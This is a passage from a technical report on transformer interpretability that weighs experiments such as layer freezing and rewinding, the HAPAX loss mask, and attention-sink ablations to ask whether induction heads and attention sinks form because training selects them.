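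The experiments with random layers and with Frozen-QK freeze some or all of the heads' weights, but not their attention patterns. They show that the loss doesn't have to shape the query and key matrices, if those are the component under study. If the component is instead the tendency to attend to the matching label, the loss still shapes it through other weights. Only MixiT freezes the attention pattern itself, and it fails. That failure doesn't prove that the pattern must be learned, because MixiT also stops attention from depending on the input, and no head could find a match without that dependence.

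Success with frozen weights is less surprising when the network is wide enough. Dong and colleagues prove that a single layer with random query and key matrices can approximate any continuous function of the preceding tokens as closely as desired, over a bounded range of inputs. Their proof uses many heads. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for transformers whose weights are all random, including the embeddings. With a suitable prompt, such a network can estimate a function's value at a new point by averaging known values, with nearby points counting for more. A very wide network might therefore pass a freezing test regardless of what training does to an ordinary network. The test is more informative when the frozen network is the same size as the network whose history is in question.

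Holding parts fixed again reduced memorization more. On the same kind of random associations, Dong and colleagues' standard model memorized all of them, Frozen-QK 69%, MixiT 67% and Frozen-MLP 19%. Frozen-MLP had half as many trainable weights as the standard model, which accounts for some of the loss, but it also stored fewer bits per trainable weight (1.13 against 2.98).

### Returning layers to their starting values

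The success of Frozen-QK does not show what happens to the query and key matrices in an ordinary run, where they receive gradients like all the other weights. In the two-weight network, the run with *a* frozen at 0.5 succeeded because *b* grew to compensate.

Rewinding shows this compensation. If we return only *a* to 0.5 in the ordinary trained network, the output falls to 0.47 of the target and the loss rises to 0.140. The value of *a* is the same as in the frozen run, but *b* was not trained with *a* held at that value.

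In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset one layer of a trained image classifier to its values from before training, left the other layers unchanged, and measured the error without retraining. In a separate test, they gave the layer new random values from the same distribution as its initial ones.

In a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its starting values greatly reduced accuracy, but resetting a later layer did little harm. Replacing any layer's values with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. The trained network therefore depends on the particular random values its later layers started with, and hardly on how training changed them. In this respect, the starting values resemble a co-opted component, because chance produced them and the rest of the network learned to work with them.

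The loss can move the later layers' weights a long way even if the finished network doesn't depend on the change. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights had moved and found no obvious relation between that distance and the damage from rewinding.

The researchers rewound blocks of layers one at a time in a finished residual network. They also trained new networks with all of these blocks either frozen at their starting values or removed. The table compares the error rates.

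| Network and images | Ordinary | One block rewound (average) | Blocks frozen throughout | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

Rewinding many blocks together did much more harm than one would expect from the single-block figures. Networks that tolerated the rewinding of any one block often failed when all of these blocks were rewound together, though about half of the layers could be rewound together if they were chosen carefully. Freezing the same blocks from the start did far less harm than rewinding them together. Both procedures leave those blocks at their random starting values, but with freezing, the other blocks train with those values in place and can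 adjust to them.

The removal column is a useful control when freezing does harm. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the network with frozen blocks did worse than the one without those blocks. At least part of the harm must therefore come from the random blocks themselves, so the increase in error overstates the value of learning them. With ResNet152, the frozen blocks lowered the error by almost 6 points compared with removal, so random layers can be useful.

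In some networks trained with weight decay and batch normalization (a rescaling of activations that stabilizes training), returning a layer to its state after the first epoch did more damage than returning it to its state before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that aggressive early learning disturbs the weights and that later training rebalances them. It would therefore be a mistake to read successive rewinds of these networks as a history of gradual construction.

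The training recipe changes the results too. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, gave individual layers new random values in 50 ResNet-50 models trained on the same image dataset. They scored how much this changed each model's output probabilities, on a scale from 0% to 100%. One convolutional layer averaged 36% across the models but scored 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which alters the training images. No layer was dispensable in every model.

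The natural companion to Frozen-QK would be to rewind the query and key matrices of an ordinary language model, but none of these studies did so. If rewinding destroyed the induction heads, the ordinary run must have changed those matrices in ways that the rest of the network came to rely on, even though another run could do without such changes. If rewinding did no harm, the finished network didn't need the changes, but the loss might still have produced them. A researcher would have to follow the gradients in the ordinary run to find out.

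### Why the comparison needs an untrained network

Some of what looks learned in a trained network also appears in a random one, as the probes of an untrained encoder showed for arithmetic. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and they scored each explanation by how well it predicted which tokens activate the feature.

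In many settings, especially in the larger models, the trained and random versions received similar scores. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable representation. The scores fell nearly to chance, so the similarity does not come from a scoring method that rates every feature highly. A random network that receives consistent token vectors apparently preserves enough of the text's structure to yield features that a language model can explain.

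Features in random models tend to respond to only one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers, while features in trained models respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference, so a high score can't show that a feature came from training.

Researchers can also randomize part of the analysis tool instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the directions or the activation patterns of an autoencoder's features at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, in which researchers change a feature to change the model's output. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. A feature that passes both tests may therefore depend little on the autoencoder's training, let alone the model's.

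One of Zhong and Andreas's experiments comes close to an untrained baseline for the induction circuit. They left the token and position embeddings random along with the layers and trained only the unembedding, which reads the final activations. Accuracy on the look-up task was 17.7%, compared with 100% when they trained only the embeddings and left the unembedding random. The random layers can therefore support the look-up, but only after training changes the embeddings that enter them. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops these same random mechanisms or builds different ones.

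## Induction heads and in-context learning: training without the loss on copied text

Singh and colleagues trained small transformers on a single look-up task. A language model trained on ordinary text learns many abilities at once, and its induction heads might contribute to many of them or only a few. To find out, researchers have changed the loss so that it no longer rewarded copying, retrained the model and checked which abilities it still acquired.

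### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt to do better, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ways of measuring it. One is few-shot accuracy, where the prompt contains a few worked examples and then a new question. The other compares the model's loss early and late in a long text:

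token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

A positive value means that the model predicts better once it has more text to draw on.

Few-shot tasks also come in two kinds. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the question, as when the model has to pick the first of three listed words. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply the answer itself. For example, given a few countries with their capitals and then "Egypt", it should produce "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt for an induction head to copy.

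### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in large models, including abstractive tasks. They suggested that the circuit could match similar items rather than identical ones. In a 40-layer model, they found a head that copies repeated random tokens, like any induction head, but also attends to the corresponding word in another language during translation.

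The main evidence was timing. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed at that level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't build the usual two-layer circuit, showed none of these changes.

Olsson and colleagues recognized that induction heads and in-context learning might both result from some other development, such as the model learning to pass information between layers. So they changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the "smeared key" design, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

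k_j → σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The key now holds information about the previous token, so a single layer can do induction. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the jump, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual. Barez and colleagues cite this experiment as an intervention on the formation of the circuit. The result also weakens the rival explanation, since a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to take information from.

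But both results depend on the token-loss difference. When Olsson and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, most of the changes during the jump involved repeated text. The model got better at finishing "Dursleys", but it got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The jump might therefore reflect copying alone, while more abstract abilities develop in some other way. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for large models mainly correlational.

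### Heads that begin as induction heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this helped the model recover the right answer.

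In 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads were mostly different, but function-vector heads also tended to have fairly high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads lowered it substantially. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did.

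In the Pythia checkpoints, induction heads appear around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, training shaped these heads first for copying and later for a different use. Yin and Steinhardt also consider an alternative explanation, that these heads may combine induction with something else.

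They also point out that no head changed from function vectors to induction. This adds little support for the stepping-stone conjecture, because induction came some 15,000 steps earlier and few heads could have changed in that direction. A stronger objection to the conjecture, which they raise themselves, is that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

To test the conjecture, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training.

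### Removing the reward for copying

Suppressing induction heads directly is difficult. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) first tried penalizing the attention pattern of induction heads, like the penalty on syntactic attention in BERT. The model learned to read the same information from a neighboring position and kept copying. They also tried resetting the weights of any head that showed the pattern strongly. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way developed about three times as many such heads as an ordinary one. Training tends to rebuild copying while the loss rewards it, which is a sign that the loss selects for copying.

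Their successful method, HAPAX, changes the loss instead. (The name comes from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.) It leaves out the loss at position j if the token there and the one before it have already occurred as a pair, that is, if some earlier position i has

(x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j)

In the sequence "red fox saw a hen . red fox saw a dog", where each word and the full stop is one token, the rule masks the second "fox", "saw" and "a" because "red fox", "fox saw" and "saw a" have all occurred before. It keeps the second "red" and the word "dog" because ". red" and "a dog" are new. The model still receives the masked tokens as context, but its predictions of them do not count towards the loss.

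Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one ordinary and one with HAPAX. Both followed the Pythia recipe for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX masked 31.7%. The ordinary loss is therefore

0.317 × (mean loss where copying works) + 0.683 × (mean loss elsewhere)

Ablation removes a head after the loss on copied text and the loss on other text have both shaped its weights. HAPAX instead leaves out the loss on copied text at every training step, which is close to retraining the model without a use for copying. If training selects induction heads because copying lowers the loss on that text, they should fail to form or form only weakly under HAPAX.

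However, HAPAX not only removes the reward for copying but also trains the model against it. At "dog", an induction head would promote "hen", and HAPAX keeps the loss for that mistake. At every position where the loss remains, copying what followed the previous token earlier in the text gives the wrong answer. Suppose a token has occurred once before, and the token that followed it then follows it again 40% of the time. With no other information, a model minimizes the ordinary loss by giving the repeat a probability of 40%. When the successful repeats are masked, the best probability is zero.

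### What happens to copying

To measure copying, Şahin and colleagues showed the models a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last token, and had the models predict it. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's.

Masking almost a third of the positions also reduces the amount of training, which might explain the drop. As a control, the researchers trained a third model, masking the same number of randomly chosen positions in each context. They trained it for only 5,000 steps, but copying appears within that time in an ordinary run.

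| Model at step 5,000 | Repetition accuracy | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions masked | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The control did almost as well as the ordinary model, so the effect of HAPAX depends on which positions it masks. The earlier experiments on class selectivity and syntactic attention had no such control.

The loss figures also suggest that the HAPAX model avoids copying. Its loss was no higher than the ordinary model's at the non-copyable positions the researchers checked. If the whole gap of 1.09 in average loss comes from the 31.7% of positions that can be copied, the HAPAX model's loss there must be about 3.4 higher, so it typically assigns the correct token a probability about 30 times lower. Its accuracy on repeated passages of natural text also fell as training went on.

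HAPAX training produced few strong induction heads. The researchers scored each head by the share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head should copy. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads exceeded 80% at some point in training, most of them after a sudden rise. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, after a gradual rise over 1,800 steps. With two further seeds, ordinary training produced 8 and 9 such heads, and HAPAX produced 1 and 2.

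Wang and Murfet (2026) found a similar result in *Patterning*, using a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and four seeds per condition. They measured how the attention heads respond to each training token and reweighted the tokens most closely tied to induction, which are largely repeated sequences. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. A weight of two or four made them form sooner and score higher. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. The clamping experiments left open why these first-layer heads form. In this small model, at least, they seem to form largely because the induction circuit uses them, unless the reweighted tokens also rewarded them for some other reason.

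Together, these experiments are good evidence that most of the strong induction heads form because of the loss on copyable text. In this report's terms, those heads are adaptive for copying.

### What happens to the other tasks

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can succeed by copying it. The researchers therefore repeated the test using examples that did not include the right answer. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

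| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

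Overall, the HAPAX model does about as well as the ordinary model on the standard test and better when the answer is kept out. It is usually much worse on extractive tasks. For example, it correctly picks the first of three words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

The HAPAX model's advantage when the examples omit the right label is partly an artifact. A model that copies a label from the examples will be wrong, while one that avoids repetition will tend to give a label it hasn't seen, which is more likely to be right. In a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model's accuracy on a sentiment task rose from 28.8% on the standard test to 86.7% when the right label was omitted, while the ordinary model's fell from 61.9% to 20.6%. Omitting the right label doesn't make the task easier, so the HAPAX model was probably avoiding the labels in its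 prompt.

The fairest comparison is on tasks involving word forms, word meanings and translation, where the right answer is rarely among the examples and excluding it barely changes the results. The HAPAX model does better on both groups of tasks, although its translation accuracy is very low. One reason may be that HAPAX averages the loss over only the remaining positions, so each one counts about 1.46 times as much as in ordinary training. Whatever the reason, these abilities don't depend on strong induction heads.

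Improvement on abstractive tasks doesn't depend on the sudden transition. When the answer was kept out of the context, the ordinary and HAPAX models began to improve on these tasks at about the same time. In the extra seeds, both stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose together. The token-loss difference, however, jumped in the ordinary models and fell below zero in the HAPAX models. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed it using only positions where an induction head couldn't have found the answer, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues used to date in-context learning therefore mostly shows when a model learns to copy.

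Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) report apparent counterevidence in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They estimated which training passages most promote induction heads in Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters. Leaving out these passages, at most a tenth of the data, delayed or weakened both induction heads and in-context learning, while repeating them strengthened both. They call this direct causal evidence that the two are linked. But they measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls over a long text, so the result may not apply to abstractive tasks.

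Promoting induction heads doesn't reliably help with few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed random 20-token sequences, each repeated twice in a row, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but few-shot accuracy hardly changed. The added sequences displaced natural text and made the models worse at predicting it, which could have hidden a small benefit. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained without the added sequences had stronger induction heads and did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks. Some of those tasks were extractive, so copying may explain part of its lead.

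### Why weaker induction heads remain

If the copying loss builds induction heads, gaps in the HAPAX mask could explain why some remain. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with similar embeddings, so a model can still lower its loss by copying one as the other. Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter version that also masks pairs of similar tokens, with 52.5% of all positions masked. Repetition accuracy fell by 89%, compared with 66% under HAPAX. Average accuracy on abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9% on the standard test, though the stricter mask also removes a lot of useful training signal unrelated to copying. Translation accuracy rose to 7.9%.

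Initialization may also contribute. The researchers inserted the output of an early layer with a previous-token head, taken from the ordinary model at step 5,000, into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that stood out were also among the top five in the finished ordinary model, and two of the HAPAX model's top three heads gained in the same test. Some heads therefore start with a slight tendency towards the induction pattern. If the model learns previous-token heads for another purpose, such as putting together words that span several tokens, weak induction patterns could be a by-product. But 0.122 is far below 0.8, so initialization may influence which heads become induction heads without explaining how strong they get.

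The mask itself may be another reason. At the positions that still count toward the loss, the token that followed last time is always wrong, so a head that finds this token can lower the loss by suppressing it. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest induction scores, six suppressed the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. These heads may be adaptive for suppression, and their attention alone would not show whether they suppress or copy.

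### Whether the ordinary run reused its induction heads

HAPAX shows that a model can acquire abstractive abilities without strong induction heads, but not that an ordinary model does. As in the three-weight network, ordinary training may use a route that a retrained network can do without. An ordinary language model might turn induction heads into function-vector heads because the induction heads are already there, while a HAPAX model builds function-vector heads another way. Function-vector heads do form under HAPAX, and ablating them harms performance on abstractive tasks.

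The two models seem to work differently. In the ordinary model, ablating just the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. The same kind of ablation did less damage in the HAPAX model. Since previous-token heads are also half of the induction circuit, the ordinary model may well share parts between copying and its other in-context abilities. But the ablations were done at the end of training, so they can't show which use came first.

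The evidence also has practical limits. The main comparison uses one seed per condition. The two extra seeds ran on different hardware with a different number format, so they support the general pattern but not the exact figures. All the billion-parameter runs stop by step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads emerge in Pythia according to Yin and Steinhardt, so later reuse would not show up in them.

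The main HAPAX and ordinary models started from the same random weights, so a researcher could run a more direct test by identifying the heads that change from induction heads to function-vector heads in a longer ordinary run, then following the same heads under HAPAX. If they became function-vector heads without an induction phase, that phase probably contributed little. If different heads became function-vector heads instead, the researcher could fork the ordinary run, apply the mask only after induction heads have formed, and compare the result with a run masked from the beginning. This would show whether having induction heads speeds up later development.

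## Attention sinks and massive activations: retraining with a changed architecture

HAPAX changes the loss but not the architecture, whereas researchers who study attention sinks have mostly kept the loss and retrained with a different attention mechanism. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. Sinks usually come with massive activations, which are a few activation values thousands of times larger than the typical one.

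Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average each head's attention to the first token over a passage and count the head as a sink head if the average is above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B are sink heads. The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, set the cut-off at 0.8 and count 46% of heads in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

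### How a head does nothing

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens whose values are 0, 3 and 6 (real values are vectors). If no token is relevant and all three scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the head adds 3 to the residual stream. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

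Now suppose the first token always gets a score of 5. Its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰ + e⁰) = 148.4 / 150.4 = 0.987

and the head adds only about 0.06. If the third token becomes relevant and scores 10, it takes 99.3% of the weight and the head adds 5.96. The sink therefore keeps the head almost silent by default without stopping it from acting.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that starts every text. The marker's value vector is the shortest in the passage, so attending to it changes little.

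### How early layers inject massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short sentence's hidden state are massive. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. The massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

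*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values through the layers. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Block 4, an MLP block, writes the huge values into the residual stream. The contributions of later blocks in those dimensions are hundreds of times smaller, so the values persist until block 62 cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

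For a token with massive activations, the early MLP block's output in one of these dimensions is roughly

λ × (s · h)²

where h is the block's normalized input, s is a direction that the affected dimensions share and λ is a very large number. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. The first token reliably lines up with s because it can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever the rest of the text. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items produce massive activations when they come first.

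Normalization connects the large values to the sink. Before each block, these models divide a token's activations by their root mean square. For example, tokens with activations (2000, 1000, 1, −1) and (2000, 1000, −3, 2) both become (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) to two decimals. Because the differences between the tokens almost disappear, a head computes nearly the same key for the first token in every text and can learn queries that match it.

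### Removing them from finished models

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) became infinite. Zeroing four ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive ones to their average values also did no harm, so the model relies on them as constants rather than as information about the text.

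Removing the sink can be just as destructive. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with a start marker always in the first position. When they left the marker out at test time, the share of sink heads fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. But models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink, and their loss was about 2.70 with or without a marker at test time.

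These are endpoint ablations, so they don't show why training produced sinks and massive activations.

### Limiting the mixing, or working around softmax

Barbero and colleagues believe that sinks prevent "over-mixing". Each attention layer adds an average over other tokens to a token's representation, and after many layers the representations can become too alike. A head that attends to a sink mixes in almost nothing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' representations much more when the researchers removed the start marker. This fits their account, but Gemma was trained with the marker, so any damage from removing it could have the same effect.

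They also write that since sinks are widespread and come from gradient descent, "they must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". Gould and Lewontin objected to this kind of inference in biology, because a trait can be widespread as a result of how the organism is built.

The account predicts that longer contexts produce more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models with different context lengths, each on 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, while the losses were comparable.

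Gu and colleagues attribute the sink more to softmax itself. They see it as a place for attention that a head doesn't need but must assign somewhere, because its scores have to sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this with a task in which a head should act only at a trigger token. A softmax head can't reach a low loss unless it attends strongly to a sink from the other positions. A head with ReLU scores, which needn't sum to one, solves the task with almost no attention on the first token.

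The two accounts overlap, because a head that contributes almost nothing also limits mixing between tokens. They differ on whether a good language model needs sinks, which retraining can test.

### Another place for the attention

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head an extra learned key k′ and value v′ that don't depend on the text. The head can attend to this pair as if it were another token. They trained three GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens: a standard one, one with a learned token in front of every text, and one with the extra pairs. All three reached a validation score of 3.04, which the paper calls perplexity but is much more likely a loss. Massive activations disappeared only in the model with the extra pairs. Most of that model's attention went to k′, so k′ had become the sink in place of a token in the text.

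Gu and colleagues separated the key from the value in models with about 60 million parameters. They also tried attention without the sum-to-one rule by passing each score through a sigmoid, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores.

| Attention in the 60-million-parameter model | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
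| Learned extra key, with its value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned extra value, no key | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not add up to one | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to add up to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The extra key absorbs the attention even though it contributes nothing to the output. The extra value adds a constant to the output but cannot receive the surplus attention, and the sink stays.

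Gu and colleagues also varied how well the extra key could replace the ordinary sink as a way for a head to add nothing. They fixed the key's value at a vector of chosen length, so that attending to the key added an unwanted constant. With length 0, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. With length 5, the figures were 44% and 4%, and with length 20, they were 2% and 26%. As the vector got longer, sinks on the first token and massive activations returned, while the loss barely changed.

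The sigmoid rows show that the sum-to-one rule matters, because restoring it restores the sink. At 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid model without the rule had sinks in 2.5% of heads, compared with 45.1% for the softmax model, but its loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07). *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) also reports mixed results at this size. On a set of language tasks, sigmoid attention averaged 49.5 against 49.4 for softmax in one configuration, and 46.0 against 50.6 in another. Dropping the rule can therefore hurt performance, though the cause may be poor settings rather than the missing sinks.

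### A gate on each head

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and multiplied each head's output by a gate:

output → output × σ(x W)

Here x is the current token's normalized activation vector, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid. A gate near 0 reduces the head's output to almost nothing. The models in the table have 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The table's second column gives the average share of attention on the first token, which is a different measure from the share of sink heads.

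| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each output dimension of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned constants that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
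| Depends on the input but can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gates in the last two rows are useful controls because they leave much of the sink in place, yet each still achieves over 40% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the extra non-linearity. Better perplexity in the gated model is therefore weak evidence that sinks do harm.

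A sink is already a kind of gate, which explains why the replacement works so well. If the first token's value is zero, the head's output is exactly

σ(log Σ e^(s_j) − s_1) × (softmax average over the other tokens)

where s_1 is the first token's score and the sum runs over the others. In the three-token example, the average over the other two tokens is 4.5 and the gate is σ(log 2 − 5) = 0.0133, which gives 0.06 as before. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the same identity for a learned number added to the softmax denominator.

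Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined what Qiu and colleagues' gate does inside a model with about 1 billion parameters. They compared the attention output before and after the gate and looked for patterns across token positions that matched the sinks' attention pattern. After they standardized each feature, closely matching patterns kept 74% of their variance and weakly matching ones kept 94.5%. When they replaced each gate with its average over features, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. So the gate shrinks the patterns that closely match the sinks more than it shrinks the others. But they define a sink as any position that gets at least half as much attention as the most attended one, so every attention map has a sink, even if its attention is spread fairly evenly. They also show that the gate weakens the gradient flowing back through the first token's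 value, so it could suppress sinks in more than one way.

### Suppressing one without the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing in each run. They measured attention sinks using Gu and colleagues' method.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
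| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a function that squashes each activation separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Gate per head, computed from current activations | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate per head, constant | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

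The normalization changes greatly reduce massive activations but leave the sinks in place. Because they bound each block's output, huge values can't build up in the residual stream, and the model makes the first token recognizable in some other way. Massive activations can therefore produce sinks but aren't necessary for them.

Small heads nearly eliminate sinks, but they also make the model worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys, but it also has less room for everything else. Using 512 heads of size 8 restores the total size, but the perplexity is still 10.7, and 11% of heads have sinks. We therefore can't tell how much of the worse performance comes from losing sinks.

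The experiment in the last row suppressed sinks without adding a replacement part or raising perplexity. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant text. If they are right, this experiment removes the use for sinks without changing the architecture, as HAPAX does for copying. However, Gu and colleagues computed their sink measure on passages of 64 tokens. If Sun, Canziani and colleagues did the same, they measured sinks only at positions where this model was trained with no loss.

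This result fits poorly with the over-mixing account, under which a model trained only for long contexts should need sinks most. The maximum context length also made little difference when training also counted short contexts, with 42% sink heads at 256 tokens and 46% at 4,096. These models are far larger than those of Barbero and colleagues, so the comparison is loose. Qiu and colleagues test more directly whether long contexts require sinks. On a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens, their gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5. After a further extension to 128,000 tokens, the scores were 58.8 and 31.7. Long contexts therefore don't require sinks, but they may require some limit on mixing, which a gate also provides.

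### A finding that full removal hurts

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that weakening sinks helps but eliminating them hurts. They took the pretrained model Qwen3-4B and, in the layers after massive activations appear, zeroed part or all of the first token's input to attention.

| Share of the first token's input set to zero | Average score, zeroed only at test time | Average score, zeroed during fine-tuning too |
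|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 62.2 |

Shi and colleagues did not retrain the model from scratch, and they list the effect on pretraining as an open question. Their result is consistent with the retraining experiments. A short period of adjustment recovered over nine-tenths of the 26-point fall, so most of the fall occurred because the network had had no chance to adapt. Zeroing the whole input also deletes anything else that later layers read from the first token, which may account for some of the remaining 2 points.

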